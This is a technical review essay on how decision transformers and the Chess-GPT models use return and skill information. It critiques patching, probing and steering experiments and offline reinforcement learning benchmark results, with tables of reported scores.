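The return values Bloom gives for these runs do not fit the behaviour he describes. He writes that the first experiment used a return of 0, and that the second used 0 for the clean run and 0.90 for the corrupted run. Elsewhere in the post, he reports that in this version of the task the model turns right 88% of the time at a return of 0, and that its prediction is uncertain at about 0.9.

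A logit difference of −0.066 makes a right turn only 1.07 times as probable as a left turn. If right had a probability of 88%, left would have 82%, which is impossible because the total would exceed 100%. With a difference of −5.096, left would have about 0.5%, leaving about 11% for the other five actions.

| Instruction | Left minus right | Return in the post | Return that fits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
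| Key | −0.066 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Ball | −8.275 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Key | −5.096 | 0.90 | 0 |

The ball run supports the same conclusion. When the instruction is a ball, the matching object is on the right, so turning right succeeds and fits a high return. Bloom instead describes the run's strong preference for right as the failure expected at a return of 0. The simplest explanation is that he swapped the labels in the second experiment and ran the first at 0.90.

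The swap leaves the value of 0.87 unchanged but reverses its meaning. With the corrected labels, copying the layer-1 MLP's output from the high-return run removes most of the preference for turning toward the wrong object. The printed labels would instead mean that the low-return output removed a preference for the wrong object, which makes little sense.

This version of the task is also poorly suited to studying the return, because a right turn may only be the start of the look back. In the other three versions, changing the command reverses the turn, so the logit difference should change sign. Repeating the experiment on those versions would show whether the layer-1 MLP helps select success or failure in general, or matters only in this version.

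### The instruction direction

In October 2023, Bloom and Jay Bailey published *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, which studies how the network represents the instruction. They began with the embeddings for keys and balls on the squares where the agent might see the instruction, either from its starting position or after turning. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction separated keys from balls regardless of the square and accounted for 60% of the variation.

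If the network reads the instruction from this direction, adding objects whose embeddings point the opposite way along it should change the turn. Bloom and Bailey tested this by adding distractors to the first observation. When the instruction was a key, for example, they added the embeddings of two balls on other squares, a combination that never occurred in training. They measured the turn at the end of the corridor on a scale where 0 is the result with the original observation and 1 is the result when the instruction is actually changed.

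Two distractors together mostly scored between 0.80 and 0.90, with a best result of 0.92. Single distractors were less consistent. In one case, with a commanded return of 0, a key on one square scored 0.43 and a key on another square only 0.03. Part of the shortfall may be because two distractors moved the observation less far along the instruction direction than a real change of instruction did.

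To test whether the distractors worked through the instruction direction or through some other property of the added objects, Bloom and Bailey changed only that direction and left the rest of the observation alone. The agent's turn responded in much the same way, which is good evidence that the distractors worked through this direction. The distractors also worked on a variant of MemoryDT trained on the same data.

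Lowering the commanded return to 0 should reverse the turn, just as changing the instruction or the arrangement of the two objects does. As in the one-layer model, a constant push toward one action could not produce this reversal. The network has to combine the return with the instruction and the arrangement in a nonlinear step, which could happen in the layer-1 MLP, among other places.

MemoryDT does not follow this rule perfectly. Reversing the instruction direction often reverses the turn, but not when the objects are in the "Key-Ball" arrangement and the command is 0.892, the highest return an optimal agent can earn. This is presumably the arrangement from the patching experiments, with the key on the left. In those experiments, changing the instruction took the logit difference from −0.066 to −8.275, which strengthened the preference for right without reversing it. That the turn did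 not reverse in either case is further evidence that the two patching runs used a high return.

The shape of the response also varied. As Bloom and Bailey moved along the instruction direction, the logit difference followed an S-shaped curve in one case with a commanded return of 0.892, but looked closer to a straight line in another with a commanded return of 0. They took this as a hint that different mechanisms might be involved. The two cases also differ in the instruction and the arrangement of the objects, so the return may not be what changes the shape.

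Bloom and Bailey left the pathway that processes the return for later posts. They mentioned unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT can detect discrete ranges of return. If it can, the network may respond to many different return commands in the same way, which would be consistent with its failure to learn how return depends on time. Their attempts to trace circuits had also produced several negative results, partly because the processing was spread over many components. Bloom then moved on to language models, and no later post on the return pathway seems to have appeared.

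### Whether the return is just another token

A reader of Bloom's May post questioned his claim that the return token makes decision transformers unlike language models, asking how it was more than another input token. Bloom agreed that it was just another token, but said it was unusually predictive of the training data because it came from a labelled episode.

The same attention heads and MLPs process return, observation and action tokens, with no separate pathway for the return. But because the return is computed from later rewards, it can help the network predict upcoming actions even when past observations and actions leave them uncertain. A language model would get the same kind of information from chess transcripts that each begin with the game's result.

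For BabyAI, a larger set of gridworld tasks with written instructions, Bloom was inclined to drop the return token and train a behaviour clone, which he expected to be easier to train. He had already trained some clones that performed well and suggested studying one alongside a decision transformer. Comparing the two on the Memory task could show which parts of MemoryDT's processing exist only because of the return.

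### Circuit studies since 2023

No published study from 2024 to October 2026 appears to have replicated the MemoryDT patching result or traced a return token's full circuit in a gridworld model. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* noted in 2024 that researchers had fewer tools for understanding decision transformers than for language models.

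The closest later work, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), looks for representations of a maze's connections inside transformers that solve it. Earlier work had struggled to intervene on features found with linear probes, so this study trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. It then used decision trees to find which features indicated each connection. The same method could be used to look for features in MemoryDT that respond to particular ranges of return, and changing those features would test whether they affect the turn.

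*From Memories to Maps* (2025) trains a transformer on navigation tasks modelled on rodent behaviour. The network receives records of exploration in a new environment and has to infer from them how to reach a goal. MemoryDT might similarly use past actions to infer which agent it is simulating, but this transformer has to infer the environment's layout and goal, not how well the agent should play.

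## Offline reinforcement learning: out-of-range targets and altered return inputs

The gridworld studies looked inside small networks but tested them on a narrow range of commands. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have commanded returns far above anything in the training data and retrained decision transformers with the return inputs merged, moved or removed. They have not traced circuits, but their results rule out some explanations of how the network uses the return internally.

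### Benchmarks and targets

Chen and colleagues tested their 2021 model on four Atari games and on D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes. For each Atari game, they trained it on 500,000 time steps recorded from an agent as it learned. The D4RL tasks use simulated robots such as Hopper (one leg), Walker (two legs) and HalfCheetah, which earn reward mainly by moving forward. "Medium" data comes from a single policy about a third as good as an expert. "Medium-replay" data contains everything an agent did while training up to that level, and "medium-expert" data is half medium and half expert play. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

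Users of these models usually want the best possible score, so they commonly command out-of-range targets. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes the usual practice as starting from a return above the theoretical maximum. Chen and colleagues commanded roughly the best recorded return on Breakout and Pong, and roughly five times that on Qbert and Seaquest. They commanded an expert's return for most of the robots, but HalfCheetah did better with half of that, which they attributed to the lower relative returns in its data.

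### Did the model extrapolate on Seaquest?

Chen and colleagues also plotted calibration curves for eight tasks, using the medium-replay data for the robot tasks. Achieved and commanded returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, when the commanded return was high enough, the model achieved a higher return than the best episode in its data. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that a decision transformer can sometimes extrapolate.

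Their game scores make this less clear. They also trained a behaviour clone with the same architecture but no return input. Dividing the targets by one or five gives the approximate best recorded return:

| Game | Best recorded return | Commanded return | Decision transformer | Clone without returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | 90 | 77 | 41 |
| Qbert | 500 | 2,500 | 2,216 | 2,464 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
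| Seaquest | 290 | 1,450 | 1,129 | 969 |

On Seaquest, the behavior-cloning model, which receives no return token, averages more than three times the best return in the data. On Qbert, it averages about five times the best return and beats the decision transformer. A model can therefore exceed the recorded maximum on these games without a return token. The decision transformer's lead on Seaquest is smaller than the 189-point spread between its three training runs.

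It would be surprising for a clone to beat its best example so easily, and the two columns may use different scales. Atari training programs often clip each reward to at most 1 while reporting the full game score, and a single hit in Seaquest is worth many points. If the recorded returns were clipped, the best recorded episode may have scored much higher than 290, and the model may not have beaten it. Checking the stored rewards would show whether they were clipped.

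The calibration curve is still evidence that the command changes play on Seaquest, because the achieved return rose with it. The curve also shows that the network can play competently on inputs it never saw in training. In an average episode with a command of 1,450, the return token falls from 1,450 to about 1,450 − 1,129 = 321, so it stays above every recorded return throughout.

### Models that collapse and models that level off

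*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the decision transformer with RvS, a feed-forward network without attention that takes as input the current state and the average reward wanted per remaining step. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, RvS matches the decision transformer on most D4RL datasets, which suggests that conditioning on return matters more than the transformer does. But RvS reached those scores with a target tuned separately for each environment.

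On Walker with medium-replay data, RvS's achieved return rises with the commanded return up to about the best return in the data and then drops sharply, while the decision transformer's levels off. On Walker's medium and medium-expert data, both models remain stable at high commands. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to the many poor episodes in the medium-replay data, which leave the models little high-return data to learn from.

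They then set the target return to an expert's return on nine datasets and averaged the results over ten training runs. The table shows the results for four of these datasets and the average over all nine. CWBC is their method for making high target returns safer to use.

| Dataset | RvS | RvS with CWBC | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
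| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 |
| Average of nine | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

RvS fails badly on HalfCheetah but is far ahead of the decision transformer on Hopper, and their overall averages are close. On Walker, the two score almost the same at this target return, although one has fallen from a peak and the other has levelled off. A model whose score levels off can therefore score as low as one whose score collapses.

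### Can attention ignore the return?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the decision transformer stays stable because its attention layers can ignore a return token with an unfamiliar value, whereas RvS has to process the return together with the state. They tested this with DT-Concat, a decision transformer that joins the return and state of each time step into one token. DT-Concat's performance followed the target return closely and fell quickly once the target went out of range, which they took as confirmation of their hypothesis.

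The experiment shows that having separate tokens matters, but layer normalisation is another possible reason why. After normalisation, very large returns all give nearly the same return token, so the network's response can level off even if it attends to the return as much as before. In a joint token, a large return also shrinks the state's share of the normalised token. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally long at a return of 1, the state part has 71% of the token's length at that return, but only 20% at a return of 5. DT-Concat might therefore fail because it can no longer read the state clearly, rather than because it can no longer ignore the return.

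Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how attention changes as the command rises. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by feeding a trained decision transformer an extreme return while forcing it to use the attention weights from a run with an ordinary high return. If performance still levelled off, reduced attention would not be needed to explain the plateau.

CWBC shows that a network's performance can level off without attention when target returns go out of range. The method gives good episodes more weight in training and adds a conservative penalty. For episodes in the top 5% by return, the penalty raises the return inputs above the best recorded return and still trains the network to choose the recorded action. RvS with CWBC learns to treat an impossible target like a very high one. On Qbert, with a target five times the recorded maximum, the penalty alone raised RvS's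 score from −0.4 to 12.4 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. The decision transformer scored 15.4.

### Competence or disregard

If raising an already high return command has little effect on a model's score, the model may have followed the command up to the limit of its ability, or it may respond the same way to every command, including low ones. The plateau alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

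Low commands and a clone without returns help tell these cases apart. If a model plays poorly when the command is low and well when it is high, it uses the return, and the plateau begins where its range of behaviour ends. If it plays equally well at both, it disregards the command over that range. The clone shows how much of the score needs a command at all. In Chen and colleagues' results:

| Robot | Data | Decision transformer | Clone without returns |
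|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| Hopper | Medium | 67.6 | 63.9 |
| Walker | Medium | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-replay | 36.6 | 4.3 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 82.7 | 27.6 |
| Walker | Medium-replay | 66.6 | 36.9 |

On medium data, where one policy produced every episode, the return input makes little difference to the score. A plateau there could easily be the score of a model that copies the policy and ignores the command. On medium-replay data the decision transformer leads by 30 to 55 points, so its high scores probably do depend on the return. (The clones here are feed-forward networks, which Chen and colleagues found stronger than transformer clones, so the comparison changes more than the return input.)

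Even on mixed data, a network that only sorted returns into "high" and "low" could do about as well as one that tracked their exact size, provided the user always asked for a high return. Behavior clones trained on just the best tenth of the medium-replay data scored 40.8 on HalfCheetah, 70.6 on Hopper and 70.4 on Walker, close to the decision transformer overall. The near-diagonal calibration curves on HalfCheetah and Walker are better evidence that the network distinguishes returns more finely.

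### How much attention goes to returns

In *A Trajectory is Worth Three Sentences*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the attention in a decision transformer trained on Hopper's medium-expert data. They summed the last layer's attention weights over one episode for each pair of token types, counting both directions together, so "return and state" includes returns attending to states and states attending to returns. For comparison, the last column gives the approximate shares if every token spread its attention evenly over the three types.

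| Types of token | Measured share | Share with even attention |
|---|---|---|
| State and state | 26% | 11% |
| State and action | 23% | 22% |
| Return and state | 20% | 22% |
| Return and action | 17% | 22% |
| Return and return, plus action and action | 14% | 22% |

Attention between different token types makes up 60% of the total, and Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude from this that it is more important than attention within a type. But evenly spread attention would put about 67% there. The measured pattern differs from an even spread mainly because states attend so much to other states.

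The totals are also a poor guide to what influences the action. A decision transformer predicts the action at the state token, so in the last layer only attention from state tokens can affect the prediction. Attention from return and action tokens, which account for about two thirds of the map, changes vectors in that layer that the action prediction never uses, and the action loss does not directly train it. Splitting the shares by direction would fix this.

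Tanaka and colleagues found little attention to returns. However, they used a different robot and different data, looked at the first layer, and counted only attention from the current state token. The two results therefore do not contradict each other, and neither gives a general figure for decision transformers.

Wang, Xu and colleagues used their measurements to design the Decision Transducer. It first processes returns, states and actions in separate encoders. The state and action tokens then attend only to the return tokens, so no other tokens compete with the return for attention. The network adds the result to the state and action tokens, and a final layer combines the two to choose the action.

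The new route makes the Decision Transducer more sensitive to extreme commands. On medium-replay data, both it and a decision transformer of similar size handled commands up to about 1.2 times the best recorded return. Beyond that, the Decision Transducer's score dropped steeply, while the decision transformer's did not. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that the return matters less to the decision transformer because state–state and state–action attention make up 49% of its total attention. This is weak support, since pairs involving a return make up at least 37%, and elsewhere in the paper they call those pairs important. The comparison between the two models is better evidence and suggests, as with DT-Concat, that the way the return enters the network affects how the model responds to out-of-range commands.

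Removing the return route and retraining the model lowered the average score over six datasets from 88.0 to 56.4. The score fell from 91.2 to 16.8 on Hopper's medium-replay data, but only from 109.0 to 107.7 on Walker's medium-expert data. Sending the return to state tokens alone gave an average of 78.4, and sending it to action tokens alone gave 67.0. The higher score with state tokens fits a design that predicts actions from those tokens. But each of these versions also has fewer layers and parameters than the full model, so some of the drop in score may have nothing to do with the return.

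### Are earlier return tokens redundant?

In their January 2026 paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that a decision transformer needs only the latest return token in its window. Successive return tokens differ by the reward received between them, so a list of returns is equivalent to the latest return together with the past rewards. For example, return tokens of 3, 3 and 1 contain the same information as a latest return of 1 and past rewards of 0 and 2.

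Only the latest return token describes the future. In the standard theory of decisions with incomplete information, an agent acts on its belief about the current state, which it infers from past observations and actions, not past rewards. If those observations and actions determine what the agent needs to know, the older return tokens add no information.

The argument has limits, some of which Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Past rewards can help when they contain information that the observations lack. They can also make learning easier when similar observations lead to very different rewards. A decision transformer learns to predict recorded actions rather than the best ones, so if several players produced the data, past rewards could help it identify who is playing, unless the observations and actions in the window already reveal those rewards.

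Wang, Liu and colleagues' model, the Decoupled Decision Transformer (DDT), leaves all returns out of the transformer. The transformer processes only observations and actions, which shortens its input from $3K$ tokens to $2K$. The latest return $R$ then adjusts the final vector $x$ before a small network predicts the action:

$$(1+\gamma(R)) \odot \mathrm{norm}(x) + \beta(R)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is layer normalisation and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A single linear layer computes the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ from the return. Because of the scale, the return can reverse a feature's effect as well as push toward one action. If $\gamma$ is −2 for some entry, the multiplier is −1, and a feature that favoured an action now counts against it. In a task like Memory, a low command could therefore turn "go to the matching object" into "go to the other one".

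Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained a "blocked" decision transformer to find out whether removing old returns was enough. It masks every return token except the latest and is otherwise unchanged. They trained four DDT models per dataset and ran each for 100 episodes.

| Dataset | Decision transformer | Blocked | DDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
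| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Walker, medium | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 106.8 | 107.7 | 111.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.6 | 107.9 | 109.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
| Average | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

Masking the old returns raises the score by only 0.4 points on average, which supports the claim that they are redundant on these tasks but counts against the stronger claim that they do harm. DDT's gain of 7.6 points must therefore come mostly from something else, such as the way the return enters the model or the shorter sequence. Hopper's medium data alone accounts for 45% of the gain.

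An earlier experiment also suggests that older return tokens matter little. Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the last step of each Hopper episode, which makes every return token in an episode identical, so the older ones add no information. Scores fell only slightly, from 82.7 to 78.5 on medium-replay data and from 107.6 to 107.3 on medium-expert data. In the puzzle game 2048, where reward is also rare, DDT, the blocked model and the ordinary decision transformer all scored 0.93 out of 1.

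These comparisons show that a network trained without old returns can play as well as one that has them. But an ordinary decision transformer may still use its old return tokens, because training doesn't favor the latest copy when several contain the same information. MemoryDT, for example, attends to its seventh return token. Testing whether a trained model uses the old tokens would require changing them without retraining and checking whether the action changes.

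DDT would be convenient for circuit research because the target return cannot change its attention weights or anything else inside its transformer. The target's whole effect passes through one known linear layer and the small network after it. For a given history, raising the target moves the adjusted vector along a straight line, and nothing in that layer limits how far it goes. It is therefore worth testing whether DDT levels off or collapses at extreme targets. Wang, Liu and colleagues report scores but no calibration curve.

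### Following the command instead of maximising the score

A model can score well when given a high target return and still ignore low targets. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested this on several variants of the decision transformer, using targets spaced 100 points apart and averaging 30 episodes for each. They found large gaps between target and achieved returns, and on HalfCheetah the achieved return hardly changed with the target. Methods that train the model to choose actions with a high estimated value scored well but tended to produce high returns whatever the target.

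The HalfCheetah result conflicts with the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues reported for the same robot. The data could explain the conflict, because Chen and colleagues used medium-replay data, which contains many levels of play, whereas a model trained on a single policy's episodes would have few examples of other returns. Differences in the models or their training could also matter. Sweeping the target return for one trained model per dataset, using the same code, would separate these causes.

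Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-Align DT, adds a second network that estimates the future reward from each action. During training, the method raises or lowers all the return tokens in the window by a random amount. It penalizes the model if a higher return leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower return to an action with a higher one. They report that this brings achieved returns much closer to the commanded ones. Because the penalty only corrects the order, a model that ignored the return would choose the same action both times and incur no penalty. The model must therefore still learn to respond to the command from the ordinary imitation loss.

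Tanaka and colleagues' Return-Aligned Decision Transformer changes the architecture instead. It separates the returns from the states and actions, then feeds the returns back into each block in two ways. One step attends only to return tokens, including earlier ones. Another scales and shifts each state or action vector according to the return at the same time step, much as DDT does at the end of its network. Compared with an ordinary decision transformer, the model reduced the average gap between commanded and achieved return by 54.9% on the robot tasks and 34.4% on Atari, and each addition also helped on its own.

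This result fits Tanaka and colleagues' view that the ordinary model gives returns too little attention, but doesn't confirm it. The additions provide new routes and parameters, and a direct route could improve calibration even if the old attention heads already passed on plenty of information about the return. The attention step also resembles the one in the Decision Transducer, which failed beyond 1.2 times the recorded maximum, so better calibration within the data's range may come with less stability outside it.

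## Chess-GPT: reading player skill and changing it

A bare chess transcript does not state the players' strength, so a researcher has to find the network's estimate of it before trying to change it. Adam Karvonen did both in 2024 with two small transformers known as Chess-GPT. He introduced them in January in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* and described the steering experiments in March in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*. Later that year he combined both pieces of work in a conference paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*.

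### The models

The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. Both have a residual stream of width 512 and eight attention heads per layer. Karvonen trained them from random weights to predict the next character in 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess website. Their 1,023-character context window holds about 92 turns, where a turn is one move by each player. The training text contains moves but no player ratings. Lichess publishes those, so Karvonen could use them as labels for his probes.

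The larger model makes legal moves about 99.8% of the time, and the smaller model 99.6%. Karvonen tested their strength against Stockfish 16, a chess engine with adjustable skill levels. Against level 0, which he puts at about 1300 Elo, the larger model scored 64% and the smaller one 46%. None of 100 sampled games matched a training game by the tenth turn, so the models were not just replaying memorised games.

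### Reading skill with a probe

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, because skill is hard to judge from the first few moves. The probe's average error was 150 points, compared with 215 points for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

An untrained transformer's activations depend on the text even though it has learned nothing about chess. Its attention heads mix information from earlier characters into each position, and a probe can detect some of what remains, perhaps the number of checks or captures so far. A probe on the untrained network therefore gives a baseline score for what surface features and the spread of ratings alone can achieve. Only the trained network's improvement over that baseline is evidence that it learned about skill during training.

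Most of the games in this first test were between players rated from 1550 to 1900. If ratings followed a bell curve with half of them in that range, a probe that always guessed the average rating would have an average error of about 207 points. The untrained network's probe may therefore have learned little more than that average.

Karvonen then gave the probe an easier task, separating players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. These are the best accuracies for each network:

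| Network | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

In the larger network, training cut the error rate from 30.7% to 9.5%, a gain of 21.2 percentage points in accuracy over the untrained network. If the two groups were equally common, comparing the trained network's 90.5% accuracy with the 50% expected from random guessing would attribute 40.5 points to training, almost twice the actual gain.

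The task leaves out everyone rated between 1550 and 2050, so players in the two remaining groups are at least 500 points apart. At a 500-point gap, the stronger player has an expected score of 0.95. High accuracy therefore shows that the network distinguishes clearly strong players from clearly weak ones. The average error of 150 points better indicates how precisely a probe can read the network's estimate of skill.

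The probe's estimate of White's skill may also depend partly on Black's moves. Chess sites usually pair players with similar ratings, so a blunder by either player is evidence about both. Testing the probe on games between players with very different ratings would show whether the network keeps a separate estimate for each player. If the network has only one estimate for the whole game, raising that estimate would also make it predict stronger moves by Black.

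### Why accuracy peaks in the last layer

The skill probe is most accurate at the last layer. Probes that identify the piece on each square are most accurate earlier, at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model and layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. Because of this difference, Karvonen hypothesizes that the skill estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers.

Probe accuracy may also peak late because, by the last layer, the residual stream contains the network's prediction of the next character, which should already reflect the players' apparent strength. If the network predicts a poor move, a probe can use that prediction to classify the player as weak. Some of the accuracy at the last layer may therefore come from the effects of the skill estimate rather than from the estimate itself. An estimate that became accurate only at the last layer would also come too late to influence earlier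 layers.

Karvonen called it peculiar that probes on the untrained networks also became more accurate in deeper layers. This may be because each random layer combines more characters, so deeper activations reflect longer patterns in the text. Whatever the cause, a rise in accuracy with depth is not by itself evidence that a network computes skill step by step.

### Two ways to make a skill vector

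The classification probe has two lists of 512 weights, $w_{\text{high}}$ and $w_{\text{low}}$. Multiplying each by an activation $x$ gives a score for "strong" and a score for "weak". With $p = w_{\text{high}} - w_{\text{low}}$, and leaving out any constant term, the probability that the probe assigns to "strong" is $1/(1+e^{-p\cdot x})$. Karvonen's first skill vector is $p$, and he steers the model by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream:

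$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

The probe's log-odds for "strong" then change from $p \cdot x$ to

$$p \cdot x' = p \cdot x + \alpha \lVert p \rVert^2 .$$

A positive $\alpha$ therefore always raises the probe's skill score for the player, and a negative one lowers it. This follows from the algebra alone, so it is not evidence about the network. Testing whether the network's moves also change requires having it play games.

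Karvonen computed the second skill vector without the probe, using a method he calls contrastive activations. He averaged the activations between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first.

The contrastive vector and the probe's weight vector can point in different directions. Suppose two entries of the activation are each 1 unit higher on average in strong games, but the second has twice the standard deviation and varies independently of the first. The contrastive vector gives them equal weight. The best linear classifier gives the second entry only a quarter of the first one's weight, because it is noisier evidence. Someone who wants to move an activation toward those of strong games needs the contrastive vector, because it describes how strong games differ from weak ones, while the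 probe's weights describe how best to tell them apart.

Karvonen reports that the contrastive vectors worked better in every skill test. He did not search all the possible settings, but these were the best he found:

| Model | Aim | Contrastive vector: layers | Contrastive vector: $\alpha$ | Probe vector: layers | Probe vector: $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Raise skill | 11–15 | 0.1 | 13–15 | 2.5 |
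| 16 layers | Lower skill | 1–15 | −0.1 | 7–15 | −1.1 |
| 8 layers | Raise skill | 4–7 | 0.1 | 5–7 | 0.6 |
| 8 layers | Lower skill | 3–7 | −0.2 | 5–7 | −1.2 |

The layer numbers appear to start at 0, which makes 15 and 7 the last layers. The two sets of scales are not comparable because Karvonen normalized the probe vectors to length 1 but not the contrastive vectors.

A contrastive scale of 0.1 moves the activation by a tenth of the average gap between strong and weak games. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so adding the vector at five layers moves the activation by about half the gap if the vectors at those layers are similar. The edits that lower skill are larger. Under the same assumption, they total about 1.5 times the gap in the larger model and about the full gap in the smaller one.

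Karvonen added the vectors to a fixed term in each layer's MLP, which has the same effect as adding them to the residual stream at every character. They therefore act from the first move, although he derived them from turns 25 to 35. He observed that they stayed effective throughout the game.

### Results against Stockfish

Karvonen had each version play 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0 from the normal starting position, and 5,000 more from positions reached by 20 random moves. He stopped games after 90 turns because the model's context window was nearly full. If Stockfish's evaluation then put one side ahead by more than about a pawn, he counted the game as a win for that side. The win rates below count a draw as half a win.

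| Model | Opening | No steering | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers | Standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers | Random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | Random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

(The unsteered models score slightly better here than in the earlier tests, perhaps because Karvonen limited Stockfish by the number of positions it could search instead of by time.)

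The larger model's win rate falls by more than three quarters when games begin with random openings. Adding the skill vector raises its win rate on these random boards from 16.7% to 43.2%, but raises it by only 2.7 percentage points on standard boards. Under the Elo formula, these gains equal about 232 and 23 rating points. The smaller model gains about 155 rating points on random boards and 36 on standard ones.

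With 5,000 games per version, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 1.8 points, so the small gain on the standard board is probably real. It may be slightly inflated, since Karvonen reports the best of the settings he tried. He attributes the gain's small size to the training data, where the average rating is 1690. On this account, the network already predicts the moves of players stronger than itself, so shifting its predictions toward even stronger players adds little.

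The large drops in the last column are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because many kinds of damage to a network would make it lose games, and these edits were also larger than the ones that raised skill. An arbitrary change is much less likely to make the network win more games, so the gain on random boards is the most informative result.

The best probe vectors raised the random-board win rate to 42.2% in the larger model and 24.7% in the smaller one, less than the contrastive vectors did. The paper also lists probe vectors that lowered the win rate to 7.9% and 3.8%, on standard boards according to the caption. Those drops would be bigger than the ones from contrastive vectors on standard boards, which would contradict the claim that contrastive vectors always worked better. The claim would hold if the games were on random boards, so the caption may be wrong.

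### Why random openings weaken the model

Karvonen's explanation is that the network infers that the players are weak. People who open with random moves are probably not good at chess, so a good predictor should predict more bad moves. In the earlier example, where each poor move multiplied the odds of a weak player by four, five poor moves would multiply them by about a thousand. Karvonen's skill probe also classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

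A reader of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* raised another possibility. Twenty random moves might leave one side far ahead by luck and pull everyone's results toward 50%, in which case 43.2% could already be good play. Karvonen tested this by pairing a stronger and a weaker version of Stockfish:

| Random opening moves | Level 2 against level 0 | Level 15 against level 9 |
|---|---|---|
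| 0 | 81.2% | 65.5% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| 40 | 77.9% | 67.5% |

The stronger engine kept its advantage after 20 random moves, though Karvonen warned that it always played White, which could favour it in random positions. Even if random moves pull win rates toward 50%, that could not explain Chess-GPT's fall from 69.6% to 16.7%. Stockfish chooses its moves by analysing the current position, not by predicting them from earlier play. The main remaining explanations for Chess-GPT's decline are the history of bad moves and the unfamiliar positions they lead to.

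The steering result shows that the network had ability it was not using. At each layer, Karvonen added the same vector of 512 numbers in every position of every game, so the vector contained no information about where the pieces were or which move was good. The network must have computed that from the transcript, and the vector only changed how it used the result. This conclusion holds whether or not the vector represents skill.

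It is harder to show that the network leaves this ability unused *because* it infers weak players. The probe's 99.4% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Karvonen trained the probe on human games and gave it only two possible answers. It has to label a random opening either strong or weak, even if the activations resemble neither. Running the untrained network's probe on the same games would be a useful check. If that probe also classified nearly all of them as weak, surface features of the text would be enough to explain the result.

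The network's internal representation of the board might also be less accurate in strange positions. *ChessGPT* (Gillin, 2026) describes a different model, trained on about 40,000 games. In one position that looked like a normal opening except that White's king had moved from e1 to f1, Gillin's probes still placed the king on e1. In other positions, they misplaced many pieces at once. Karvonen's models may be more robust because he trained them on far more games. The reader who suggested the Stockfish comparison also wondered how confident Chess-GPT's board probes are after 20 random moves. Measuring the probes' accuracy on those boards would show how much of the lost strength could come from errors in the network's representation of the board.

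A third possibility is that the vector concentrates the network's probability on the most likely moves. After a random opening, the network may spread its probability over many moves. If the program samples its moves, concentrating the probability could win more games without changing the network's estimate of player skill. Zhang and colleagues' chess transformers improved in this way at lower temperatures. Playing the random-board games at a range of temperatures, without steering, would test this explanation.

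A model that Karvonen had already trained offers a more direct test. It was trained on 5 million games in which a version of Stockfish rated 3200 played White, so it had few or no weak White players to imitate. If it also lost most of its strength as White after a random opening, inferring weak players could not be the main reason for the loss. Karvonen said this model played 100 to 200 points better than the ones trained on human games, but that he had not assessed its abilities in depth.

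### Why only about half the strength returns

Random openings lower the larger model's win rate by 52.9 percentage points, and the skill vector restores 26.5 of them, or half. The smaller model recovers 46% of its loss. Karvonen suggested that the larger model gains more because it has more latent ability. But measured in rating points, both models recover about 54% of what they lost, so the larger model's bigger gain is roughly proportional to its bigger loss.

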